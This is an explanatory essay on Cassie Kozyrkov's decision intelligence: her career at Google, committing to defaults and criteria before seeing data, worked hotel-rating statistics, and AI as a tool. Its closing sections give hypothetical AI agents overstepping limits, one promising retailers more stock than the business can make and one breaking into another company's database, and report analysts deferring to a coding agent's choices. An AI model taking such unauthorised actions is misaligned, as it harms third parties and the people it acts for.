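# Cassie Kozyrkov and decision intelligence as a discipline

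## Why did Google want a new discipline for making decisions?

Decision intelligence is the discipline of turning information into better actions at any scale, from one person's choice to a computer system that makes the same kind of choice millions of times. The term predates Google's use of it, but Cassie Kozyrkov, a statistician who grew up in South Africa, gave it this meaning at Google, where she was chief decision scientist from 2018 to 2023. Her version combines data science (learning from data and building systems that act on it) with the sciences that study how people and organisations choose. According to Kozyrkov, Google's staff lacked training that covered both.

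### Kozyrkov's training and career

Kozyrkov studied economics and statistics at the University of Chicago, then did graduate work in neuroeconomics, the study of how the brain makes decisions, at Duke University and in mathematical statistics at North Carolina State University. In Jon Fortt's interview *How AI can make us better decision-makers, with Cassie Kozyrkov* (2025), she described these subjects as several ways to approach one problem. Economics studies how to allocate scarce things, and time is scarce even for people with plenty of money. She calls statistics the discipline of changing your mind under uncertainty, in which a person starts with what they already intend to do and asks what evidence would persuade them not to. Psychology and neuroscience study how people actually choose and whether they could choose better. An undergraduate adviser at Chicago had no idea what job this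 combination would lead to.

Published biographies disagree about Kozyrkov's degrees. Datanami's *People to Watch 2019* (2019) credited her with two doctorates, one from Duke and one from North Carolina State, while Built In's *Cassie Kozyrkov* lists only the Duke one. Jones (2023), in *Google’s ‘chief decision scientist’ explains why she left the company*, reported a bachelor's degree in economics from Chicago, a master's in mathematical statistics from North Carolina State and a partly completed doctorate at Duke. Kozyrkov's own answer should settle whether she has a doctorate. When Fortt asked how many PhDs there were, she said that none "were harmed in the making of this person". She had been a doctoral student at North Carolina State when her adviser accepted a post at Berkeley and could not take students along, and a summer internship at Google turned into a career. Her Duke degree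 is less clear. She calls it "technically a graduate degree", and in 2024 the university inducted her into a society that, according to Duke Graduate School's *Few-Glasson Alumni Society*, honours graduates of the school. She could have a Duke degree without finishing the doctorate if the university awarded her a master's along the way, as American doctoral programmes often do.

According to Datanami, Google hired Kozyrkov as a statistician in 2014, after ten years of data science consulting. She rose to technical director and chief data scientist in the Office of the Chief Technology Officer, and became chief decision scientist in March 2018. Jones reported her departure in September 2023, to write, teach and speak on how business leaders make decisions about AI.

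### The fields that Kozyrkov joined

In the May 2018 GCP Podcast episode *Decision Intelligence with Cassie Kozyrkov*, Kozyrkov sorted the branches of data science by how many decisions are at stake, rather than by their algorithms, as people usually do. Descriptive analytics involves no decision, and the analyst simply plots the data to see what is there. Statistical inference is for one or a few important decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to launch a product. Machine learning is for repeated decisions. The same mathematics can serve all three. A straight line fitted to sales figures can describe last year, help a manager judge whether a price rise hurt demand, or produce nightly forecasts for ten thousand shops.

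In ordinary programming, a programmer works out the steps from input to output and writes them down. For some tasks nobody can do this. Anyone can see that a photograph shows a cat, but hardly anyone could explain how their brain worked that out from the coloured dots. In machine learning, the engineer instead collects many photographs, each with the right answer attached (the label), and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule connecting the photographs to the labels. Specialists call this rule a model, but Kozyrkov prefers "recipe" because she has learned that not everyone knows what a model is. She calls the whole technology a "thing labeler".

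The decision sciences study how people choose. They include psychology, economics, neuroscience and decision analysis, which is a formal way of comparing options by their likely consequences and how much one cares about each. The managerial sciences overlap with them and deal with decisions inside organisations, including who has the authority to make them, where money and staff should go, and what behaviour a bonus scheme will encourage. Kozyrkov told the GCP Podcast that typical data science courses leave out incentive design, cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment. A business student would learn about all three, but probably not how to build a system that acts on the results.

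### Why one half was not enough

*Why Google defined a new discipline to help humans make decisions*, a July 2018 Fast Company article by Ciara Byrne, gives the reasons for the new discipline. The first was scale. Machine learning allowed Google to repeat one decision an enormous number of times, along with any mistake in it. Byrne gives the example of training pictures in which someone has labeled rabbits as cats. An algorithm learns what a cat is only from the labels, so if rabbits are regularly mislabeled, the finished system will label rabbits as cats too. One wrong label among a million would probably make little difference. A routine test may not reveal a consistent error, because the test pictures often come from the same people with the same misunderstanding, and the system then scores well by agreeing with them.

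The remedy in this example is for somebody to decide what counts as a cat, tell the labellers, and look at the pictures, none of which requires better mathematics. On the GCP Podcast, Kozyrkov illustrated the need to check the data with the example of a student who is supposed to learn calculus from a pile of textbooks. Someone has to open the books first, because if they contain Japanese and English vocabulary, what the student learns from them will be no use in the calculus exam.

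A Google Maps project shows how quickly such questions go beyond engineering. Kozyrkov worked on a machine learning system for removing duplicate business listings, so that a search for coffee would not return twenty slightly different entries for one café. The system was hard to score because a business can have any number of duplicates, as she told Reshama Shaikh in *Interview with Cassie Kozyrkov, Chief Decision Scientist at Google* (2018). Suppose that one café appears twenty times and ten other businesses appear twice each. If the score counts surplus listings removed, a system that fixes only the café beats one that fixes only the other ten businesses, by nineteen to ten. If it counts businesses fixed, the second system wins by ten to one. Sampling listings at random can also skew the evaluation, because an inspector is twenty times as likely to draw the café as a business with a single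 entry. The right count depends on what bothers the people who use the map, and somebody has to decide that before a statistician can report whether the system works.

According to Byrne, data scientists had learned to assume that the questions they were given were already well framed. University teaching encourages this habit, because professors set problems that have a right answer and students never see the other ways those problems could have been set. Kozyrkov, who includes herself in the criticism, told GCP Podcast that statisticians spend years being rewarded for using the most complicated tool they have, and leave university inclined to keep doing so, believing that they are rescuing the decision-maker. How much rigour a decision deserves depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the decision-maker knows and the statistician usually does not.

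Decision-makers were not doing their part either. Byrne reported that Kozyrkov had watched executives follow their biases with the data in front of them. In her account, a person looks over some numbers, reaches an emotional tipping point, decides, and afterwards believes the decision was based on the numbers. She told GCP Podcast that an average hotel rating can have this effect on someone who has not set a cut-off beforehand. She also described to Fortt psychology experiments in which the researcher plants a choice, such as a preference for red, and the participant sincerely gives another reason for it, perhaps that red was a grandmother's favourite colour. She named no particular study, and choosing a colour in an experiment is quite different from making a business decision. Still, her examples show why more data would not by itself solve the problem, since an executive who already wants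 to launch can find support in a large spreadsheet as easily as in a small one.

Neither existing profession covered the whole job. The decision sciences had a good deal to offer on how a person might think a choice through, but little on how to engineer a choice that software would repeat at Google's scale. Data science covered the engineering but not the thinking. Kozyrkov had learned both by studying the subjects one after another, which took years and which she did not recommend to anyone else. Having a data scientist and a manager work together could meet part of the need without a new discipline, and much of her early work at Google consisted of arranging this. But the two need enough common training to know what to ask each other for. She told Shaikh that leading a data science group takes a "double black belt", in the business and in the technical work, and that the two skills rarely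 develop in one person.

### From an unofficial job to a public name

Some parts of Google needed a new discipline more than others. Kozyrkov was first a decision-support intern with a large group of statisticians who worked very close to Google's main source of revenue. She told Fortt that the group worked in a highly regimented way, both in what the decisions were and in how to approach them; people who can quickly move billions tend to have settled who is in charge. She then took a permanent job in the New York office, among products less closely tied to revenue, and found a wide gap between the people responsible for decisions and any data or engineering work that might have helped them. It was often unclear who the decision-maker was.

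Kozyrkov began filling the gap without being asked. Google had no statistical consulting service, so she built one by persuading specialists to lend their "20 percent time", the fifth of the working week that employees could use for work outside their main project. Teams could now discuss their project plans with a statistician. She also wrote courses teaching decision-makers how to work with data specialists. Colleagues sometimes asked what her role was and why she was doing this work, which eventually became her job. She did it partly out of sympathy for the experts, who would otherwise work for months on problems that nobody had specified properly.

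This history makes the case for the discipline narrower and more believable. Google already had orderly decision-making in the part of the business where mistakes cost most, and Kozyrkov was trying to bring something like it to the parts that had developed without it. The claim that it helped is her own judgement. She spoke to Shaikh of an "incredible boost" from adding the social and managerial sciences to applied data science, but gave no measurement.

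For some time the approach had no name. In 2018, Byrne reported, Google renamed its applied data science training "Decision Intelligence Engineering" and offered it to the public. Kozyrkov had announced the plan on GCP Podcast two months before Byrne's article, saying that Google had a lot of internal training material, that there was not much outside the company, and that it would start to share what it had. Google may also have had a commercial motive. Kozyrkov was by then chief decision scientist of Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and machine learning tools to other firms, and customers who know what to use such tools for are likely to buy more of them. On the same podcast she advised companies that they might not need researchers to invent algorithms, since Google Cloud and others were already building them. A commercial motive would not weaken the reasons that Byrne reported,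 but it would help to explain why Google presented an internal course in clear thinking to the world as a discipline.

### How far the training reached

The usual evidence for the programme's success is its scale. According to the biography published with the GCP Podcast episode in May 2018, Kozyrkov had personally trained over 15,000 Google employees in machine learning, statistics and data-driven decision-making. The conference organiser O'Reilly gave the same figure that year, adding that the trainees included executives and non-technical staff and that Kozyrkov had advised more than a hundred teams. Byrne gave a figure of 17,000 in July, but the biography published with Shaikh's interview in October still gave 15,000, so these texts were evidently not always up to date. By 2023 the count in ACLI's *Cassie Kozyrkov*, a speaker's page from an American life insurers' association, had risen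 to over 20,000 people and over 500 projects. APB Speakers' *Cassie Kozyrkov* repeats both numbers and adds that Google had to hold lotteries for places at the live workshops, whatever the size of the auditorium.

Most of these figures come from promotional biographies, and a speaker agency's repetition of them is not independent confirmation. If they are roughly right, about three quarters of the people had taken their training by May 2018, before the public launch of the new name. The totals therefore largely reflect the popularity of Kozyrkov's teaching in statistics and machine learning. They would also count someone who sat in an auditorium the same as someone who received a term of close instruction.

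The totals measure reach. To learn whether Google's decisions improved, someone would have to compare trained teams with similar untrained ones, or the same teams before and after training, by a standard chosen in advance. The biographies that accompany the GCP Podcast episode and Shaikh's interview include no such comparison. Kozyrkov advises decision-makers to write down how they reached an important decision and what they knew at the time, so that they can judge its quality later. Records that would help with a comparison may therefore exist, but outsiders are unlikely to see them. She told Jones that a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from discussing the decisions she had helped to make at Google, and the company did not respond to Jones's requests for comment.

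## How does Kozyrkov define decision intelligence, and how does it work in practice?

Most of the vocabulary of decision intelligence comes from Kozyrkov's *Introduction to Decision Intelligence*, an August 2019 essay that Jonathan Low's business blog reposted as *Entering the Era Of Decision Intelligence*. The essay defines the discipline by its purpose, which is to turn information into better actions. It also defines it more broadly by its subject, as a discipline "concerned with all aspects of selecting between options". A historian's study of how generals chose their battlefields would fall within that subject, but it would serve the purpose only if somebody chose better after reading it.

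In the essay, Kozyrkov defines a decision as any selection between options by any entity. A computer executes a decision when it labels a photograph as cat or not-cat, and a manager makes one when considering whether to launch the labelling system. The definition has to be this broad for one discipline to cover both.

Kozyrkov reserves the term "decision-maker" for the person who frames the decision and sets its objective, though people in many companies would use it for whoever can stop a project. A computer or a lizard can take one action when others are available, but she does not call the computer a decision-maker because responsibility for its outputs rests with the humans who created it. This is clear enough when one team builds and uses a system. If a hospital buys the system from a supplier, the supplier's engineers chose the examples it learned from and the hospital's managers chose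 to rely on it. Kozyrkov's definition does not specify how they share the responsibility.

Kozyrkov also has a test for whether someone faces a decision, which is that learning something new must be able to change what they do. Suppose a manager has promised the board a launch in March and will go ahead whatever the customer survey shows. By this test, the manager has nothing left to decide and can cancel the survey. Kozyrkov thinks the test is worth applying because people in that position are usually looking for a way to feel better about their choice, and they can stop spending time and money on that. The test is slightly at odds with her wide definition, under which the manager did select between launching and waiting. The two are compatible if the manager made the decision when promising the launch, and no information can improve it now.

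Kozyrkov's essay calls decision intelligence a "new academic discipline", but Google had named its training Decision Intelligence Engineering the year before. O'Reilly's introduction to a podcast interview with Kozyrkov describes it as an "interdisciplinary field". The word "engineering" implies that practitioners can use the subject to build things that work. An academic discipline needs researchers who share questions and methods, criticise one another's findings and train successors. The essay lists questions, nearly all of which Kozyrkov credits to an older subject such as economics or psychology. That supports "interdisciplinary field", the most modest of the three labels. She would have liked to call the whole subject "the decision sciences", but that name was already used for its qualitative half.

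### The two halves

The decision sciences, the qualitative half of decision intelligence, cover how to set up a decision and how the human brain handles information. Kozyrkov lists some of the questions each field asks. Economists ask whether a measure is incentive-compatible, meaning that people who try to score well on it will do what the organisation wants. If a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish, they may hang up on difficult customers. Decision analysts ask how good a decision needs to be and how much to pay for perfect information. If the choice between two suppliers cannot make more than £5,000 of difference, investigating them is not worth more than £5,000. Psychologists look for the emotions and biases that affect a choice, user researchers ask who will live with its consequences, and philosophers ask whether the objective is ethical.

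Kozyrkov includes these subjects because people satisfice, or take an option that is good enough, rather than optimise. Someone running from a lion is right not to stop and work out the perfect route, but similar shortcuts lead to predictable mistakes in modern life. She claims that strategies based on mathematics alone tend to do worse than those that also allow for human behaviour. She leaves examples for later, but a well-known game provides one. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players reason perfectly, and expect the others to, they all pick zero. Real groups usually average well above zero, so a player who picks zero will probably lose to one who guessed how far the others would think.

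Data science, the quantitative half, becomes necessary when the decision-maker doesn't have the facts they wanted. Someone who has framed a decision and can look up the fact it depends on can simply act on that fact. More often, a company wants to know what all its users think but can ask only a hundred of them, or wants to know next year's sales but has only last year's. Someone then has to draw a conclusion that goes beyond the data. Kozyrkov treats data engineering, the work of storing data and delivering it reliably, as a separate "sister discipline". She compares a small amount of data to a pint of ice cream from the grocery store, and a large amount to two million tons that must not melt on the way.

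On the GCP Podcast, she had sorted the branches of data science by how many decisions were at stake. The essay combines this criterion with whether the facts are complete.

| Purpose | With all the facts | With partial facts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what is there, with no decision yet | Analytics | Analytics |
| One important decision | Look up the fact and act on it | Statistical inference |
| Many decisions of the same kind | Ordinary programming or optimisation | Machine learning |

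Kozyrkov's temperature example helps explain the bottom row. A programmer who does not know how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit could have the software look up every temperature in a table. By studying the table, the programmer might notice the formula (multiply by 1.8 and add 32) and could then replace the table with it. Machine learning is useful when the examples do not cover every case and nobody can work out a good formula by looking at them.

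Kozyrkov gives the two main schools of statistics different jobs. Frequentists ask whether the data are surprising enough to make someone change a planned action, while Bayesians start from an opinion and revise it as evidence comes in. This division between actions and opinions is less tidy in practice, since a Bayesian can also choose the action with the best expected result under the revised opinion. A decision-maker who works this way does not need a default action, which Kozyrkov's own procedure requires.

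### Working through a decision

The procedure is meant to keep people from choosing a threshold after they have seen the data, a mistake Kozyrkov describes in HackerNoon's *The psychological habit most people lack*. In her example, a shopper looks up an online seller and finds an average rating of 4.2 out of 5. A shopper who wants to buy considers that high because it is above 4, while one who doesn't asks why anyone would settle for less than 4.5. A statistician could correctly show that the rating is significantly higher than 4.0, but someone would still have chosen 4.0 after seeing the rating. Kozyrkov calls a decision made this way "data-inspired" rather than data-driven. She thinks more complicated analysis makes the problem worse because it offers more ways to slice the data and makes the slicing harder to notice.

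Her remedy is to do things in a fixed order, as in the hotel booking example she discussed on the GCP Podcast. The traveller first looks at the photographs without the ratings and chooses a default action, either to book or not to book. In *The First Thing Great Decision Makers Do*, an article for Harvard Business Review, Kozyrkov advises choosing the action that is the lesser evil without further information. Someone planning an anniversary might choose not to book any hotel they are unsure of, while someone arriving at midnight in a crowded town might choose to book.

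Next the traveller sets the decision criterion, for example that guests must rate the hotel above 4.2 on average. In the HackerNoon essay, Kozyrkov describes a friend, Emma, doing the same while shopping for clothes in Brooklyn. Emma could not see the price tag on the back of a dress, so she asked Kozyrkov to read it and said she would buy the dress if it cost less than $80. Kozyrkov compares this to negotiation, where students learn to settle their walk-away point before they hear an offer.

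The traveller finds out what information is available only after this. If every guest had left a rating, the traveller could just compare the average with 4.2. Since only some guests leave reviews, the traveller has partial facts and may book a hotel that falls short of the standard or pass up one that meets it. The traveller has to weigh these two mistakes, and how bad each would be depends on the trip.

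The default action determines what the evidence has to show. In *Statistical Thinking*, published in Towards Data Science, Kozyrkov illustrates this with a friend's invitation to go out for the evening. A person who will go out unless it is raining has no use for the news that a favourite musician is playing, because they were going out anyway. That news would change the decision of a person who will stay in unless there is good music, whereas the rain would not. Statisticians use the term "null hypothesis" for the situation in which the default is a good choice. They keep the default unless the evidence makes that hypothesis look ridiculous, but keeping it does not prove the hypothesis true.

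### The hotel in numbers

Some illustrative figures, which are not Kozyrkov's, show how much the default can matter. Suppose the reviews average 4.4, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread) of 0.9, and treat them as a random sample of all guests' opinions. The standard error measures how much a sample average varies by luck, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of reviews. With 100 reviews, it is 0.9 ÷ 10, or 0.09. The average is 0.2 above the cut-off of 4.2, which is 2.22 standard errors (the z value). If the true average were exactly 4.2, luck would produce a sample average of 4.4 or higher about 1.3% of the time (the one-sided p-value). A traveller whose default was to stay away, and who set a 5% threshold in advance, would therefore book.

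With 25 reviews, the standard error doubles to 0.18, z falls to 1.11 and the p-value rises to about 13%, so the same traveller would stay away even though the average is the same.

| Reviews | Standard error | z | One-sided p | If the default is to stay away | If the default is to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 2.22 | 0.013 | Book | Book |
| 25 | 0.18 | 1.11 | 0.13 | Stay away | Book |

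A traveller whose default is to book needs evidence that the true average is below the cut-off before deciding not to, and a sample average of 4.4 doesn't provide it, however many reviews there are. With 100 reviews, this traveller would change plans only if the sample average was below about 4.05, and the traveller whose default is to stay away would book only if it was above about 4.35. Between those figures, both keep to their defaults and so treat the same hotel differently. With 25 reviews, the range widens to about 3.90 to 4.50. The default therefore matters most when there is little information, which is a good reason to choose it carefully, as Kozyrkov recommends.

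The 5% threshold limits the risk of booking a hotel that falls short, but the traveller may still miss a good one. If the true average is 4.4, a traveller who stays away by default will miss the hotel about 28% of the time with 100 reviews, and about 70% of the time with 25. Someone who would rather risk a disappointing night than miss a good hotel can choose a looser threshold. An average of 4.4 from 25 reviews would be enough to book at 15%, but at 1% the same average would narrowly fail even with 100 reviews.

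All of this assumes that reviewers resemble the other guests. Suppose only one guest in ten leaves a review, and the other nine would have given 4.0 on average. The true average is then 4.04, and the traveller persuaded by 100 reviews has booked a hotel that fails the criterion. Ten thousand reviews would only make the traveller more confident in the wrong answer. If contented guests rarely write reviews, the true average can instead be higher than the reviews suggest. The traveller can't detect either problem from the calculation, and so has to ask who leaves reviews before relying on them.

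The traveller must also decide which reviews to believe. The University of York's *Reading between the lines* (2018) describes research which found that people are less likely to question a review that fits their expectations, such as a bad review of a budget hotel. A person could set the cut-off at 4.2 and keep to it, yet still favour one answer by dismissing unwelcome reviews as fake. To prevent this, the criterion would need a rule for which reviews count.

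### Costs and surprises

In a company, the procedure can take weeks or months. Kozyrkov responds to the criticism that it is slow by advising people to save rigour for decisions that are important enough. Choosing lunch doesn't need a decision criterion, and she regards being rigorous about everything as "pointless perfectionism" that leaves a person worse off over a lifetime. A quick method may be the efficient choice, but she warns that its conclusion is still flimsy and shouldn't be relied on. She also advises practising on trivial choices, as Emma did with the dress, because the habit is hard to learn on an important one.

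This is sensible, but the decision-maker must judge which decisions are important before any of the careful steps begin. A manager who is keen on a project can call it a small experiment and skip them. In the HackerNoon essay, Kozyrkov advises data scientists who work for someone who will ignore the result to do the simplest and cheapest analysis they can until that person has had better training.

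A second objection is that people who fix their criteria early may miss something they did not foresee. Kozyrkov allows for this with what she calls existence-based decisions, in which learning that something exists is enough to upset the plan. Her example is a case of Ebola next door. Someone who learns of it should leave, whatever criterion they wrote last week, and accept in hindsight that they had framed the decision badly.

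The exception is necessary, but it gives people an excuse to change their criterion after seeing the result. A traveller who wanted the hotel and sees a disappointing average can always claim that the framing was wrong. One safeguard is to ask whether the surprise would have mattered just as much if the ratings had come out the other way. News that builders will be working outside the bedroom windows all month passes, because it would put the traveller off a hotel with any rating. The hotel's nice pool does not pass, because it was in the photographs from the start. If the decision can wait, a team can also write a new criterion and apply it to data nobody has looked at yet.

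Some apparent excuses point to a real fault in the criterion. In the seller example, Kozyrkov treats a late worry about one-star reviews as a typical rationalisation, which it often is. But a traveller who mainly wants to avoid a dreadful night has good reason to worry about them, and would have done better to set a maximum share of one-star reviews from the start. An average of 4.4 can come from guests who were nearly all satisfied, or from a delighted majority and a few who found insects in the bed. Fixing a criterion in advance stops people from changing it to suit themselves, but does not help them choose a good one, since someone determined to book could set the cut-off at 3.0.

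### Evidence that it reduces bias

Kozyrkov has taught the method for years with little change. In Microsoft's *Cassie Kozyrkov on how AI can be a leadership partner* (2025), she again recommended committing in advance to how information will drive a decision, calling this "a very simple antidote" to picking data to support a foregone conclusion. In the Harvard Business Review article, she called it the best antidote to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in light of existing beliefs. She supports these claims with everyday examples and what behavioural economists learn in their training. A direct test would randomly assign some people to set their criteria before seeing the evidence and others to see the evidence first, then compare their choices. Kozyrkov cites no such experiment in either the article or the HackerNoon essay.

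Scientists have a similar problem with their own data. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues describe researchers who form a hypothesis after they know the results, or who measure an outcome in several ways and publish only the versions that best support their conclusion. This is what the shopper did with the 4.2. Many scientists have adopted a similar remedy called preregistration, in which they record their predictions and planned analysis before they collect the data.

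Tierney and colleagues report one project in which researchers did this. Earlier experiments with fairly small samples had suggested that Americans have a distinctive attitude to work, inherited from the Puritans. A new team, which included one of the original researchers, registered the predictions of eight competing theories and tested them on more than 5,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. The Puritan theory made three main predictions. The first was that Americans would admire a lottery winner who kept working at 23 more than one who kept working at 46, and this failed completely. The theory predicted that the other two effects would be American, but they also appeared in other countries. People in all four countries misremembered someone who shirked at work as sexually promiscuous, and people everywhere except India admired needless work more when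 they judged by intuition.

The registered predictions made it much harder for a supporter of the theory to point to the two effects that appeared and call the project a success. The project still cannot show how much of the improvement came from setting the criteria in advance, because the team also used far larger samples than the original researchers and had rival theories to test. Preregistration also leaves a public record, so others can notice if a researcher departs from the plan. A traveller who privately sets a cut-off of 4.2 has no such check, and neither does an executive unless someone else keeps a copy of the criterion.

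## Why does Kozyrkov call AI a tool for decisions and not an end in itself?

Choosing a criterion carefully matters even more when software will apply it, because nobody will reconsider each case. A system that labels photographs only carries out decisions. People first have to decide what the labels are for, how to measure success and whether to launch the system. Kozyrkov calls AI a tool because it depends on these earlier decisions.

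Suppose a cat flap has a camera and is meant to open for cats but not for foxes. In a year, cats come to it 900 times and foxes 100 times. One version shuts out cats 9 times and lets in foxes 20 times, for a total of 29 mistakes. Another shuts out cats 45 times and lets in a fox once, for a total of 46. The first version is more accurate, but a household with a pet rabbit would want the second. Engineers can count the mistakes, but they can't calculate how many shut-out cats are as bad as one fox getting in. If the manufacturer chooses the more accurate version and sells a million flaps to similar households, foxes will get in 20 million times a year. The makers' choices determine how the system behaves, and a bad choice does more harm the more widely the system is used.

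Kozyrkov told Fortt that mathematics, data and code form a thin layer of objectivity in a "big, fat subjectivity sandwich". Someone has to decide what is worth automating and what direction the business should take, and those questions have no single right answer. People forget this because the calculation in the middle seems to have only one possible result.

She therefore advises leaders to start with where they want to go. Someone who wants to move two yards doesn't need a car, and someone who must be in the next city tomorrow should get one instead of hiring researchers to invent it. Her clients' big decision is typically whether to install an AI system at all. If their existing software works reasonably well, the new system has to be good enough to justify the expense of replacing it. But some companies want to call themselves AI companies, so their default action is to install AI, and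 they need evidence against it to change their minds.

A leader still needs to know something about the technology before choosing a goal. At a 2025 conference of INFORMS, a professional society for analytics and operations research, Kozyrkov described AI as "an attic full of wishes" and encouraged the audience to revisit ideas they had once dismissed as impractical. INFORMS's *AI-First Leadership* (2025) reports that she called this being "AI-first". Despite the name, this is compatible with starting from the decision if the wish came before the technology, but only someone who knows what has become possible can tell which old wishes are worth reconsidering.

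### What a tool is better at

The Decision Lab's *Decision Intelligence* quotes Kozyrkov as saying, "Machines are better than me at whatever they're for," without giving the original source. A calculator is better than she is at working out 238 ÷ 182, and a bucket is better at holding water. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on people being more skilled than machines. Even if a cat flap could recognise cats better than any vet, the household would still decide whether to keep foxes out.

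The remark challenges the expectation that framing decisions will remain a human speciality, since a machine built for framing ought to be better at that too. Kozyrkov's argument would then have to rest on purpose and responsibility. She said at the INFORMS conference that "the purpose comes from people", which can mean that people actually set the objectives, or that they should answer for the objectives regardless of who drafted them. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

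### When answers are cheap

Generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code on request, makes success harder to define. A photograph either shows a cat or doesn't, but a request for an advertising slogan has thousands of acceptable answers. Two managers can reject each other's choices without either being wrong. Kozyrkov titled a January 2025 essay *Endless Right Answers*, and that September her newsletter, *Decision Intelligence*, published two essays on measuring generative AI, one about why the measures "spark debate, not clarity".

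More answers also take longer to judge. Reading a thousand slogans at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours. On Microsoft's WorkLab podcast, Kozyrkov warned of "potentially infinite good-ish possibilities" and advised people to learn to limit their own options. A manager could satisfice deliberately by deciding beforehand to look at twenty slogans and take the best.

Instant answers remove a delay that used to protect decision-makers from their own bad questions. Kozyrkov told Fortt that a data science team might once have needed anything from a week to six months to answer, and in that time the person who had asked could realise that they had put the question badly. But asking again now takes little effort, and a poor answer may itself show that the question was wrong, so instant answers are a danger mainly to people who act on the first one.

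Kozyrkov's example of a good question was about her sore feet. She told a chatbot when they hurt, what she was doing and which shoes she was wearing, and learned that she was tying her laces too tight. If she had asked how to become as healthy as possible, she probably wouldn't have learned this. She expects a vague question to get an answer suited to the average person, with values taken from the internet or from the engineers who designed the system. She is open to AI helping with framing by suggesting questions for people to ask themselves, but she wants them to think a little first.

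A fluent answer is also easy to trust too much. Kozyrkov told Fortt that a developer could run the same question 100 times and show users how often each answer came up. Most developers don't, because this takes about 100 times as much computing and users may not value it. The confident tone is therefore partly a business decision. Repeated runs would still measure only consistency, since a system that had learned a common mistake could wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia every time.

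### Agents and badly stated wishes

An AI agent chooses its own actions as it carries out a task over many steps. Kozyrkov called a June 2025 essay on agents *Be Careful What You Wish For*. In *Former Google Chief Decision Scientist Cassie Kozyrkov on AI* (2026), an episode of the podcast Unblinded with Sean Callagy, she said that the real danger was "unskilled wishers with powerful tools". *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, makes the same comparison with old stories. In one, Tithonus's lover asked for him to be immortal but forgot to ask for eternal youth, and he withered.

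*Stop treating AI agents like mind readers* (Voloshin, 2026) describes a hypothetical small jewellery maker who tells an agent to "increase visibility". The agent promises large retailers more jewellery than the business can make. Kozyrkov described three stages to Fortt: working out what to ask, getting help, and judging whether the help is any good. Someone can reject a bad slogan that software suggests, but an agent that can act may agree to a contract before anyone reads it. The jeweller then has no chance to judge the help first, unless the agent has to stop and ask.

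Better-worded instructions would help, but nobody can list everything an agent must not do. Voloshin recommends measurable goals, along with narrow permissions and human approval, which work even when the wording is poor. For example, an agent that can't send email can't use it to promise a retailer anything. According to the summaries in Reletter's *Decision Intelligence*, a newsletter index, Kozyrkov also teaches readers in her recent essays how to supervise code they can't read, and she attributes deleted inboxes, wiped databases and 6.3 million missing Amazon orders to one repeated mistake in letting AI write software.

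### Do people still do the framing?

AI agents could take over some of the work that Kozyrkov assigns to people. For example, a company might give an agent an open-ended research problem, and the agent might design the experiments and draw the conclusions better than the company's experts would.

Kozyrkov told Fortt that judgment means deciding how to decide, including what to measure and how to approach the problem. Researchers do much of this when they choose the next experiment. An AI agent that chose experiments well would count against her statement on the Unblinded podcast that "judgment is not automatable", if she meant that AI is unable to exercise judgment. But the company using the agent would still have chosen the problem and decided what counted as progress, so the agent would be deciding how to approach smaller questions within limits set by people. The same would be true of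 an agent that ran a whole marketing campaign for a company that had decided to sell more shoes.

That defence works only if people actually choose the outer frame, and they may not do so even when they have the authority. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with the company's coding agent. For choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence, the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time.

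The random assignment rules out shared good taste as the explanation for the agreement. With two options, analysts uninfluenced by the agent would have agreed with it about half the time, whatever they preferred. If some analysts always followed the agent and the rest ignored it, the followers would have to make up 72% of the group to reach 86% agreement, since half of the remaining 28% would agree by chance. Real analysts are unlikely to divide this neatly, but the agent evidently determined many choices that were formally the analysts' to make.

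Kozyrkov could fairly reply that this is what she has been warning about. An analyst who wrote down what to measure before opening the agent could compare its suggestion with their own. That seems a sensible precaution, though the trial did not show that it works. Choosing measures alone may also be harder for analysts who have let an agent do it for years. Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT's business school, argues in a paper described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that every delegation is a choice about which kinds of judgment people keep practising.

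People can still do the framing, but they often won't unless someone makes them, so "the purpose comes from people" works better as advice than as a description of what happens.

### Who should answer for the result?

The question of responsibility is older than the current agents. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers quotes a 1995 interview in which Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab predicted that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its owner didn't want.

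The best reason to hold people responsible for what an AI agent does is that the agent can't be held responsible. Illingworth (2026) points out in *AI Agents Do Not Play Games. You Do* that an agent has no reputation and bears no consequences when it fails. A company that could blame its agent would also have less reason to restrict it. Suppose a firm asks an agent to collect some figures, and the agent breaks into another company's database to get them. Demanding an explanation from the agent would make little sense. People deployed it with internet access, and it would be up to people to tell the other company about the break-in.

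It seems somewhat unfair to blame individual employees for a step an agent took that they did not order and could not have predicted. It seems less unfair to blame the organisation that released the agent, because not knowing what a system will do is a reason to limit its access. The law often treats owners of dangerous animals in a similar way. They may have to pay for a bite even if they meant no harm and did nothing careless that day, because they chose to keep the animal.

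Kozyrkov's account is weaker on who should be held responsible, as with the hospital that buys its system from a supplier. She said on the Unblinded podcast that AI is "human decisions all the way through", but with an agent, those decisions include the user's request as well as the choices of the supplier and the buyer. Talk of unskilled wishers draws attention to the user, who often has the least control of the three. A jeweller can reasonably be held responsible for a vague instruction, but the supplier should be held responsible for an agent that bypasses a restriction the jeweller has set.

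### Is "tool" still the right word?

Kozyrkov has good reason to call AI a tool. A tool serves a purpose that comes from outside it, even when it chooses the steps. A satellite navigation system, for example, picks every turn on the way to a destination the driver has set. Illingworth likewise calls an agent a "function executor" with access to tools, and says that it has no preferences.

People who use a tool usually know roughly what it will do next, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, disputes that this holds for advanced AI. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) describes "something fiendishly complex" inside these systems that their makers can neither fully explain nor predict, and says that his fear does not depend on whether the systems are conscious. When an ordinary tool fails, it does not look for another way to do the job, as an AI agent may. Someone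 who thinks of an agent as an ordinary tool may check the instruction carefully and never check what the agent did.

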